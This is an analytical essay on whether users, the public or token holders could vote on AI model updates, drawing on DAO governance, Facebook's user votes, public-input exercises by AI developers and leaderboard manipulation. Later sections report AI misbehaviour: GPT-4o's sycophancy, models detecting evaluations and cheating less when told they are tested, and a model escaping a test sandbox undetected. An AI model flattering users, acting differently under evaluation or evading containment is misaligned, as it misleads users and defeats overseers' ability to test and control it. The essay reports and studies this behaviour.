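Optimism Foundation's *Council Dissolution Proposal* argued that delegates who were not engineers no longer needed a board to explain technical upgrades because AI could now do it. AI may be able to replace the board's explanations, but the board also had the power to reject an upgrade. The Foundation added that the board would get no operational support if it survived the vote. L2BEAT, a research group that votes as a delegate, abstained because it thought closing the board weakened oversight but saw no way for a board to function without the Foundation's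 cooperation.

In August, Optimism token holders approved the Foundation's proposal to move 546.9 million OP, worth about $50 million, from a reserve for user giveaways to a fund for partnerships and growth. The vote was 17.97 million to 10.93 million. The Defiant's *Optimism Redirects $49.7 Million Airdrop Reserve After Late Deciding Vote* reports that 8.486 million of the votes in favour came from Test in Prod, a development team that says the Optimism Collective funds it fully. Without those votes, support would have fallen from 62% to 46%, below the 51% required.

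One voter therefore decided the result, and that voter relied for income on the organisation whose foundation was asking for the money. This does not prove capture, because there is no evidence that the team gained anything from the fund. The users' group might not have prevented the result either, because the old manual left comparable spending decisions to token holders. But the users who might have received those tokens had no vote of their own on losing them.

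### Who decides who belongs

Someone has to define the groups before they can vote, and at Optimism the Foundation did this. It set the level of activity that made someone a user and the amount of fees that made a program an important app. It left out people who build tools for developers, on the grounds that they don't pay into the network directly. It also reserved the right to change the rules for users if the group became skewed towards certain kinds of people, a power it could use to correct a takeover or to remove critics.

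The definition of a quorum matters as well. During an election to Optimism's Security Council in June 2026, the Foundation changed the quorum calculation to exclude large delegates who had never voted. L2BEAT's *Governance Review 97* reports that the aim was to better reflect active participation. The change took no votes away from anyone, but it altered what counted as a valid result while the election was under way.

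Under the old manual, the Foundation could also send back most approved proposals, or carry them out with restrictions, if it judged them unsafe or unlawful. A July 2026 proposal by the Optimism Foundation describes the standard arrangement for upgrades as requiring approval from both the Foundation and the Security Council. The Foundation could therefore still have blocked a captor who won all four groups, and anyone who controlled the Foundation could have redrawn those groups.

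### Choosing members by lot

A chamber can also consist of people drawn at random from the public. Nobody knows before the draw whom to bribe, and the members can be given time and help to study the question. Someone who controls 5% of accounts may win an open vote when turnout is low, but would expect only about five seats on a randomly drawn panel of 99. Even someone who controlled 40% of the accounts in the pool would have only about a 2% chance of getting a majority.

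Ireland used such a body to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had a Supreme Court judge as chair and 99 other members, whom a polling company recruited to reflect the population. The assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017 and heard from 25 experts and 17 interest groups. In the final ballots, 87% voted against keeping the ban unchanged, and 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons.

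The assembly could only make recommendations. A parliamentary committee examined them, and the government then called a referendum. On 25 May 2018, voters removed the ban by 66.4% to 33.6%, on a turnout of 64.1%. The result suggests the members had not drifted far from public opinion, although the assembly's work may have influenced some voters.

Random selection gives a great deal of influence to the organisers, who control the draw, choose the experts, write the briefing papers and word the ballot. In early 2018 the Irish assembly discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random. The polling company's checks had missed this. The seven did not affect the assembly's work on abortion because they joined after it was finished.

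Bribery also becomes easier once members' names are known. On a panel of 99, the competitor in the earlier example, with $20 million to gain from a delay, could offer a majority of 50 members $390,000 each and still profit. Short terms of service, secret ballots and criminal penalties would help, as they do for juries.

### Chambers for an AI developer

An AI developer might divide its stakeholders into five chambers:

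| Chamber | Possible rule for membership | Easiest route to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Users | One vote per verified person | Buying or renting accounts |
| Staff | One vote per employee | Pay, promotion and dismissal |
| Business customers | One vote per paying firm | Shell companies, or discounts from the developer |
| Affected non-users | Members of the public chosen by lot | Control of the draw and the briefings |
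| Owners | One vote per share | Buying shares, or founders' extra votes |

The business customers' chamber would probably be the cheapest for an outsider to capture. If 2,000 firms usually voted, and it cost $500 to register a company and pay for a subscription, an outsider could outvote them with 2,001 shell companies for about $1 million. Outvoting 200,000 verified users at $10 an account would cost about $2 million. Weighting votes by spending would stop the shell companies but give a few very large customers control of the chamber.

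The developer's managers would hardly need to buy influence. They hire and promote the staff, set prices for business customers and, at companies such as Meta, answer to a founder who can outvote the other owners. If updates needed approval from three of the five chambers, managers could therefore get their way on most of them, even if users and the public were firmly opposed.

Staff would not always follow orders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and Altman returned. But the employees were supporting their chief executive, and many were waiting to sell valuable shares, so a staff chamber might be a poor check on a popular manager who wants to release a product quickly.

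One way to limit management's advantage is to require that either users or affected non-users consent to an update, regardless of which other chambers approve. An outsider would then have to capture both chambers to block an update, and management would need the consent of at least one chamber that it does not employ, supply or own to pass one. The developer could still weaken the rule by changing who qualifies as a user or who runs the draw, unless those changes also needed the consent of the chambers they affected. Optimism's Citizens' House had no such protection when the Foundation paused it.

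## What happened when users and the public were asked to decide?

Facebook let its users vote on its rules three times between 2009 and 2012, went against the result twice, and then stopped holding votes. AI developers have since asked samples of the public how models should behave, without promising to follow the answers. In this section, "stakeholders" means users and members of the public, except at the end, where it means token holders. We measure turnout at Facebook in user accounts.

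### Facebook's three votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms to let it keep using people's information after they left the site. Users protested, and the company reversed the change and offered them a vote on its governing documents. Facebook (2009) promised that the result would be binding if more than 30% of active users voted. The promise didn't cover products, and the company would still decide their timing and rollout alone. An AI developer that made the same promise might let users vote on its behaviour document but not on new weights.

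After the first vote, a proposed change went to a ballot only if it drew more than 7,000 comments. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, count 12 proposals in all. The first went straight to a vote, and two of the other 11 drew enough comments.

| Vote | Accounts voting | Share of active users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | 74% for the new rules | Adopted the new rules |
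| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for the old rules | Adopted the new rules |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% for the old rules | Adopted the new rules and ended voting |

Turnout in Facebook's first governance vote was about a hundredth of the required 30%, but the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reports that Facebook waived the threshold. Facebook also considered lowering it for later votes, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. The threshold was still 30% in the June 2012 vote, and this time Facebook applied it. Its statement, which appears in Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, called the result advisory because too few people had taken part. Facebook got the rules it wanted in all three votes, once because users agreed with it and twice because most of them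 didn't vote.

The final ballot included the proposal to end voting. Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, explained for Facebook that the comment rule had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. This criticism had some merit. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had helped trigger the June vote with a website that encouraged people to post comments, and many of the comments on the final proposal were copied and pasted.

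Growth had also made the two thresholds absurd, as eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* points out. The 7,000 comments needed to force a vote were 0.0035% of users in 2009 and 0.0007% by the end of 2012. Over the same period, the number of voters needed for a binding result rose from 60 million to 318 million. A small organised group could easily force a vote, but no group could realistically turn out enough voters to make the result binding.

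Facebook was partly responsible for the low turnout. To take part fully, a user had to read the changes, comment on a separate page and then vote through an app. Engelmann and colleagues found complaints from people who had discovered Facebook's email in a spam folder after voting closed. Facebook says that it also told users through their news feeds. The company was in charge of publicising the vote, even though it would get its way if turnout stayed low. It knew that messages on Facebook could raise turnout, because an experiment on 61 million of its users had shown this in the 2010 congressional elections.

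Users also had to accept or reject each document whole. In December 2012, someone who liked the new filters for private messages but wanted to keep the right to vote could not express both preferences on the ballot. Users' comments may have achieved more than their votes. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) attributes new wording on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies to the comments and to talks with regulators. Engelmann and colleagues, however, saw little or no effect on the decisions themselves.

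The 88% of voters who opposed the final changes may not have represented Facebook's billion users, since angry people had more reason to vote. A random sample of 1,000 users would have given a better estimate, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Later exercises in public input on AI mostly took this approach.

### A public constitution for Claude

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a little over 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a language model. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied some initial statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person.

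The organisers then removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, and kept the statements that had broad support across opinion groups. Requiring support across groups protects minorities from a bare majority, but it also leaves out the questions people disagree on most. Anthropic reworded the remaining statements as principles it could use in training.

About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each document. The two models did about equally well in language and math, and the one trained on the public's version showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories.

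The 1,000 participants in this experiment could shape the agenda, which Facebook's users could not, but Anthropic had not agreed to release the model they helped design. In 2024, Anthropic included one of their principles, on respect for disability rights, in the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This was a real result for an experiment of that size, although Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

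### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise that gave participants less control over the questions. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choice. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the answers, and participants did not review the Model Spec.

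To find out where the public disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The differences were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on GPT-5 Thinking's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might have interpreted it differently.

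Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. The company adopted a clarification about political content for broad audiences. It did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular people or groups, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI.

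OpenAI had reasons for caution. Participants considered each prompt on its own, so they had no occasion to think about what would happen if millions of people used a model for political persuasion, or how a rule on erotica might affect children. But OpenAI had designed the survey that way. It also did not ask participants whether the final amendments matched what they meant. It warned that it was least likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

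*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), a follow-up, looked at the reasons behind people's rankings. It used criteria that the original participants had written or rated, such as citing evidence or avoiding moral commentary. For each prompt, the researchers distilled these into at most four criteria that didn't conflict, then tested them on new answers with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before.

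The criteria predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. So a short list of agreed principles may describe a group fairly well but predict its members' individual preferences poorly. Some of the disagreement disappears when researchers compile the list. On a question about polygyny in Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted relevant Islamic context, but the short list included neither request.

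Hitzig and colleagues released the results as research data, with no commitment to train models on them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment, which was still advisory, among the methods of gathering public feedback that the company was investing in.

### A randomised test of voting rules

Inclusive.AI, a project in an OpenAI grant programme on democratic input, tested the effects of different voting rules. In its first experiments, which Sharma, Kwon and colleagues describe in *Inclusive.AI*, people with disabilities and people from the Global South voted on how an image generator should respond to words such as "CEO" and "nurse". Different voting rules produced different winners. Participants rated the process most democratic when everyone had the same number of tokens and voting was quadratic.

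In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues repeated the comparison with 114 American users of generative AI, paying each $30. The participants read GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and with each other, and then voted on four options for improving it, which the researchers had written after a pilot study.

They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Two groups used quadratic voting and two used weighted voting, in which votes are proportional to tokens. Under each rule, everyone in one group had the same number of tokens, while in the other group a fifth of the participants held 80% of them. The table shows the average share of tokens that participants put on each option. The rows add up to slightly less than 100%, probably because some people left tokens unused.

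| Rule and distribution of tokens | More specific facts | Speakers' emotions | User feedback loop | Keep the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 43.0% | 26.0% | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| Quadratic, unequal | 32.7% | 30.8% | 21.9% | 11.9% |
| Weighted, equal | 39.4% | 29.3% | 19.0% | 11.9% |
| Weighted, unequal | 40.4% | 24.2% | 18.8% | 14.0% |

The options ranked in the same order in all four groups, so this trial gives little support to the researchers' claim that voting methods significantly influence outcomes. But the averages count every participant equally, so they can't show what happened once the large holders' tokens were added up.

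In a group of 30, six people would have 80% of the tokens, or 16 times as many each as the other 24. Under weighted voting, any four of the six would have a majority. Under quadratic voting, each of the six would have only four times as many votes as each of the others, since 4 is the square root of 16. Together, the six would have as many votes as the other 24 combined, so quadratic voting would have reduced their share from 80% to 50%, which is still a lot for a fifth of the group.

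The clearest findings are about how participants felt. Giving them equal power raised their ratings of political equality by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The group using quadratic voting with equal tokens was the most confident that the process would not produce unexpected results, but the group using quadratic voting with unequal tokens was the most satisfied, averaging 4.17 out of 5 compared with 3.89 to 3.96 in the other groups. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each group had only 27 to 30 people and participants answered many separate questions.

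No developer had agreed to act on the votes, and some participants doubted that any would. Nobody had much to gain by cheating, so the trial can't show how well the rules would prevent someone from capturing the result.

### The update that users preferred

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well with users, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. Users posted conversations in which the model praised foolish business plans and congratulated someone for giving up medication.

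In two public explanations, OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, the company gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Both this comparison and the company's standard tests gave favourable results.

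Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the figures were good and the company had no test specifically for sycophancy, so it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

A comparison test can detect a mild preference but easily miss a rare harm. Suppose users prefer the new model's answer in 55% of comparisons, and the new model does serious harm in one conversation in 10,000. A test with 5,000 comparisons will almost certainly show that the new model is more popular, but it has a 61% chance of including no harmful conversation. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If each had one conversation with the new model in its first week, about 50,000 of those conversations would be harmful.

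More testing would help with rare harms, but people would still enjoy flattery. Someone who receives bad advice with a compliment may rate it highly and discover the mistake a month later, or never. The rating shows whether that person liked the answer, not whether OpenAI should give the same model to everyone.

Users also exposed the problem. Many noticed the pattern within days, once they could compare their conversations in public. They might therefore have voted against the update after a period of open discussion, even though the ratings favoured it, but they would probably have approved it if asked which version they preferred straight after trying both.

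### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o still had devoted users after OpenAI removed the worst of the flattery. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT without notice. Some people said they had lost a friend or creative partner, and they campaigned online under the slogan "keep4o". OpenAI began to restore the model for paying users within days.

GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners protested again and a petition gathered about 20,000 signatures, but this time OpenAI went ahead. By then several lawsuits had alleged that GPT-4o encouraged users' delusions or contributed to suicides, which gave the company a strong reason not to reverse its decision.

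The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because OpenAI counted all users and only subscribers could choose the model. If one user in 20 was a subscriber, about 2% of subscribers still used GPT-4o each day, which is also a small minority.

Whether GPT-4o's users could have won a vote depends almost entirely on turnout. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the 0.1% who used GPT-4o would be up to 800,000 people. If everyone else had voted at the rate of Facebook's last ballot, they would have cast about 500,000 votes, and GPT-4o's users could have won if they had all voted. At the rate of Facebook's first ballot, everyone else would have cast about 2.6 million votes and could have defeated them. Most of GPT-4o's users did not sign the petition, though. Its 20,000 signatories would have lost in both cases, even if quadratic voting had let each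 of them cast ten votes while everyone else cast one.

A win for the campaigners would not necessarily have been capture. Keeping an old model available costs money and may leave some people exposed to its faults, but it doesn't force anyone else to use it. Retirement is unusual among model updates because the developer can give each side the model it wants, as OpenAI did for those six months. It can't do that when it updates the default model, which everyone shares.

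### Leaderboards and the votes behind them

The nearest thing to a permanent public vote on AI models is a leaderboard that began as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines millions of these votes into a rating for each model. On the scale it uses, a model with rating A should beat one with rating B with probability

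1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. No developer has to follow the rankings, but a high place brings publicity and customers, which gives developers a reason to influence them.

Researchers have shown that organised voting could move a model up or down the rankings, in some cases with only hundreds of votes. Hiding the models' names makes this harder but does not prevent it. Developers can also influence the rankings without breaking any voting rule. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

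Testing many versions raises the best score even if none is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and their measured ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of ten points. The highest-rated one will score, on average, about 20 points above its true level. A developer that tests only one version gets no such advantage. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of the time, but the leading models are often so close that it would change their order.

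Private testing also lets a company find the version that voters really like most. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard for a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and was not the version it released. The released version later entered the rankings in 32nd place.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers can train on this data to win more votes. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but the differences in access were too large to dismiss for that reason.

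LMArena disputed some of the calculations and defended private testing as a way for users to try models before release. After the Llama episode, it changed its policies to make results fairer and easier to reproduce, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers. Its default rankings now also adjust for length and formatting, because voters tend to favour long, neatly laid-out answers. The adjustment should make the rankings more informative, but it means the site's staff decide which of the voters' preferences count.

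Before a vote on a model update, a developer could privately test different versions and put forward the one most likely to win approval. Voters would never see the versions it discarded. If the developer had to publish every version it had tested on users, along with the results, voters could at least see how extensively it had searched for a winning version.

### Have token holders voted on a model?

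No token-governed network seems to have put an update to a major AI model to a vote. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) conclude that community governance of how AI systems behave has been explored but not put into practice. Two projects they discuss, Modulus Labs and Giza, are considering DAO structures for networks that prove a model ran correctly, but governance there covers the network's technical settings, not the models.

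Bittensor comes closest. In each of its subnets, participants called validators score the work of competing AI services, and the network gives more weight to the scores of validators with more tokens behind them. The combined scores determine who gets paid. This works like a continuous vote on quality, and a low score can drive a service out of the market. But a provider can change its model whenever it likes, without the validators' prior approval.

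Bittensor has used a different process for changes to its own software. Under an arrangement introduced in 2023, three employees of the foundation that developed the network proposed changes, and a senate of up to 12 large validators voted on them. Each senator had one vote, so seven could approve a change. Ordinary token holders took part only by choosing which validator to support with their tokens.

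Votes within the subnets are concentrated too. In *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), Lui and Sun examined all 64 subnets then active and found that a small share of accounts held most of the tokens. Payments depended much more on how many tokens backed a participant than on the quality of the participant's work. Both researchers work for FLock.io, which runs a rival network, but they used public blockchain records that anyone can check.

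## Could voters judge a model update in time, and would the result bind the developer?

"Stakeholders" here means anyone a developer might allow to vote on its model updates, from users and staff to members of the public. If every update needed a vote, releases would queue up, and most voters couldn't assess the evidence about each one. Voters also have no good way yet to check that a developer is running the model they approved. Voting on standing rules avoids much of this trouble, because rules change slowly and depend more on values than on test results.

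### How many releases would be waiting?

Arbitrum's process for changing its software takes at least 42 days. Arbitrum Foundation's *The lifecycle and anatomy of an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP)* gives the length of each stage:

The process takes 42 days: 7 for an opinion poll, 3 for notice, 14 for voting, 8 for a first delay, 7 for a message to Ethereum, and 3 for a second delay.

The 37 days cited by the former Arbitrum Foundation executive matches the rule as it stood before a change proposed in 2024. Frisson's *Extend Delay on L2Time Lock* lengthened the first delay from three days to eight to give users more time to withdraw their money and the Security Council more time to stop a malicious proposal.

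If a developer releases λ models a day and each decision takes W days, the average number of models awaiting a decision is

L = λ × W.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. That is about one model every 12 days. Anthropic updates its largest model less often. It published *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) on 9 June, the system card (a developer's published test results) for version 5.1 on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, an average of 76.5 days apart.

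| Process | Days | Google models waiting | Anthropic's largest models waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, software changes | 42 | 3.4 | 0.55 |
| Arbitrum, before the longer delay | 37 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| Arbitrum, spending and other matters | 27 | 2.2 | 0.35 |
| Optimism's veto window | 7 | 0.6 | 0.09 |

Under Arbitrum's rules, Google would typically have three or four models waiting for approval, and voters would often be deciding on one that already had a successor. At that pace, Google would release about 30 models a year. A voter who spent two hours on each would need 60 hours a year for Google alone, not counting time spent on system prompt changes.

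The vote need not delay the release by its full length, though. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before the release. A 42-day vote that began that day could have finished in time. But METR had tested a snapshot that it later called "Model 3 Early". Voters would have been approving a version that Anthropic could still change, so the developer would have to either freeze the model for six weeks or hold another vote on the final version.

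### Fixes that cannot wait

If a model does serious harm in about 50,000 conversations a week, as in the earlier example, a seven-day vote on the fix would allow another 50,000 such conversations, and a 42-day vote would allow 300,000. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update three days after finishing the release. No DAO process described here could act that quickly without an emergency exception.

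Arbitrum has such an exception, but it saves little time. ArbitrumDAO's procedures let a proposer decide what counts as an emergency, waive the guidelines and go straight to a vote. The process still takes 35 days without the opinion poll, so real emergencies go to the Security Council. Even the council's routine upgrades, which need no token vote, take about 18 days because of the delays.

An AI developer could have a narrower emergency power, limited to restoring a version that voters had already accepted or tightening a safeguard. The developer would have to publish what it did, and the change would lapse after a month unless voters confirmed it. This would make it harder to pass off an ordinary update as an emergency. Emergency changes could still do harm, since the old version may have the fault that the update was meant to fix, and tighter safeguards also block legitimate work.

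### What voters would have to weigh

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an idea of the evidence voters would have to judge. The two products are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and only vetted customers can use it.

| What voters would need to know | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Could it speed up AI research dangerously? | Low risk; the model is well below Anthropic's own researchers |
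| Could it help someone make a chemical or biological weapon? | Yes, a known weapon, if the person has basic technical training; it cannot replace the rare experts needed for a new one |
| Could it help hackers? | It has the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released |
| Do the safeguards work? | Anthropic found no critical way round Fable's, though they block some harmless requests |
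| Could it cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions? | Low risk, where Anthropic had previously said very low |

Someone who read only the second row might well vote no. Anthropic's case for release depends on the safeguards in the fourth row, so a voter would have to judge how well they work against people trying to get around them. Anthropic itself was somewhat uncertain about its judgement on weapons. It raised its estimate of the last risk because of recent incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

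Even experienced readers disagree about such evidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next version's system card. In one biology exercise, graders rated no plan from teams using the model above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But they estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have counted as reaching it.

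Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was wrong to decide that the model fell short of the threshold for automated AI research, and cited METR's estimate that AI was making the company's research about 1.9 times as fast. If a close reader and the developer can't agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, a vote among people who have read a summary is unlikely to settle it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 60 pages to misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, with a case built from eight claims. The public version is redacted. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one, and details of monitoring could help a person or a model evade it.

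Voters would then have to rely on someone who had seen the rest, and that person's independence would matter a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers must take a good deal on trust when the company under review holds a veto. The reviewers expected future reviews to have different terms.

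### Models that recognise a test

A test result also means less if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. In 96% of runs in one set of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

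A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for cases where this did change the model's behavior by examining its internal states during an automated audit. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewing system linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving hardly any estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

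A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When a line at the start of the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and it covers only one task. Still, voters who saw only the 7% figure would have thought Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often as it did without the added line.

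Figures can also mislead voters by overstating a risk. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 45% of its attempts, Mythos 5.2 escaped AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45), and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Campaigns could accurately quote 45% to oppose the update or 16% to support it.

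### When do more voters help?

The earlier comparison between one delegate and 101 voters illustrates the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem applies when voters make mistakes independently and each has the same chance of being right. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty if each voter's chance is above one half, and falls towards zero if it is below.

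A very small difference in p is enough to reverse the result in a large electorate:

| Voters | Majority right if p = 51% | Majority right if p = 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 100,001 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Voters could be right well over half the time and still miss the harmful updates. If 95 of every 100 updates are safe, people who approve everything will be right 95% of the time but will also approve all five harmful ones. For a vote to catch those, voters must be right more than half the time about harmful updates in particular. These are likely to be the hardest to judge, because the developer's own tests will usually have caught the obvious faults.

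Independence is just as doubtful, since voters would mostly rely on the same test report, press coverage and AI models. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's votes (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always match), then the overall vote share from n voters is only as reliable as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent voters. With a correlation of just 0.05, 100,001 voters are worth about 20. Another million would make almost no difference, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ.

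So the theorem gives little reason to want a very large electorate for technical questions. A developer would gain more from helping a smaller group judge well, for instance by giving a randomly chosen panel several weeks and access to testers who disagree with one another. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, but whether a model should write erotica for adults is largely a question of values. A large and varied electorate has a much stronger claim to decide questions of that kind.

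### Acting first and asking afterwards

Arbitrum's software carries out approved upgrades, but the DAO's first proposal showed that a vote means little when someone else already controls the assets. ArbitrumDAO's *AIP-1* set out the DAO's structure in 2023 and covered a transfer of 750 million ARB to the Arbitrum Foundation. Token holders voted against it by a wide margin, but the foundation had already moved the tokens.

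The foundation then changed course and offered revised proposals, including one to put the tokens in a contract that would release them gradually on terms the DAO could adjust. Some holders wanted more, and a further proposal called for the return of 700 million ARB, worth over $1 billion, as a symbol of who was in charge. The Block's *Arbitrum proposal to return 700 million ARB fails by overwhelming majority* (2023) reports that the proposal lost by 118 million votes to 21 million.

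The holders' first vote therefore won them concessions but did not reverse the transfer. When they later had the chance to demand the tokens back, most votes were against doing so. Some holders probably thought the new terms were good enough, or that the foundation needed the money. The defeat of AIP-1 did not stop the constitution either, since Arbitrum DAO's current text states that the original took effect on the day the proposal was posted.

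An AI developer could do the same by releasing a model and holding the vote a month later. By then businesses would have built products on it, and rejecting it would disrupt their work. Even a vote before public release might come too late, because the developer's staff use new models first. According to Anthropic's risk report, several kinds of misaligned behaviour are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside customers' use than through use inside the company. To cover that risk, voters would have to approve the model before staff used it in their work.

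### Proving which model is running

A vote can't directly change the weights on a developer's servers, which Allen and colleagues call the "enforcement gap." To close it, voters would need evidence that the developer trained the model as they had decided, that the result is the model they approved, and that this model is the one answering users.

Identifying the approved model is comparatively easy. Before a vote, a developer could publish hashes of its behaviour document and its weights without revealing the weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Arbitrum publishes a hash of its constitution so that anyone can check their copy.

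But the hash would have to cover more than the weights. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a vote on those alone would approve both products, including the one with looser safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it arranged for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer queries on some risky topics. Users might therefore get a different model from the one on the ballot, for good safety reasons. Voters would have to approve the weights, system prompt, safeguards and rules for passing queries between models together.

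Showing that the package is the one in use is harder. Allen and colleagues describe three main methods of verifying a model's answers.

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | A protected part of the chip runs the model and signs each answer | Users must trust the hardware and, to some extent, whoever operates it |
| Challenge and dispute | The operator puts down a deposit, and others can rerun the calculation and challenge the result | Challengers need access to the model and its inputs |
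| Zero-knowledge proof | The operator proves mathematically that the approved model produced the answer, without revealing its weights | Proofs for large language models are still very expensive |

Disputes under the second method take little computation to settle. The two sides compare their records at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on until a single step remains. A calculation of a trillion steps takes only about 40 rounds. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, so two honest operators can get different results. Researchers have dealt with this either by making every chip perform operations in the same order or by accepting differences within a tested range. Neither approach helps when the model is secret, because outsiders can't rerun it without the weights.

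Zero-knowledge proofs would suit a secretive developer best. Allen and colleagues judge that the tools for applying them to language models are becoming more practical but are still at an early stage and don't replace ordinary high-volume service. Most of these tools also simplify the model's arithmetic, so the answer they prove may differ slightly from the normal model's answer.

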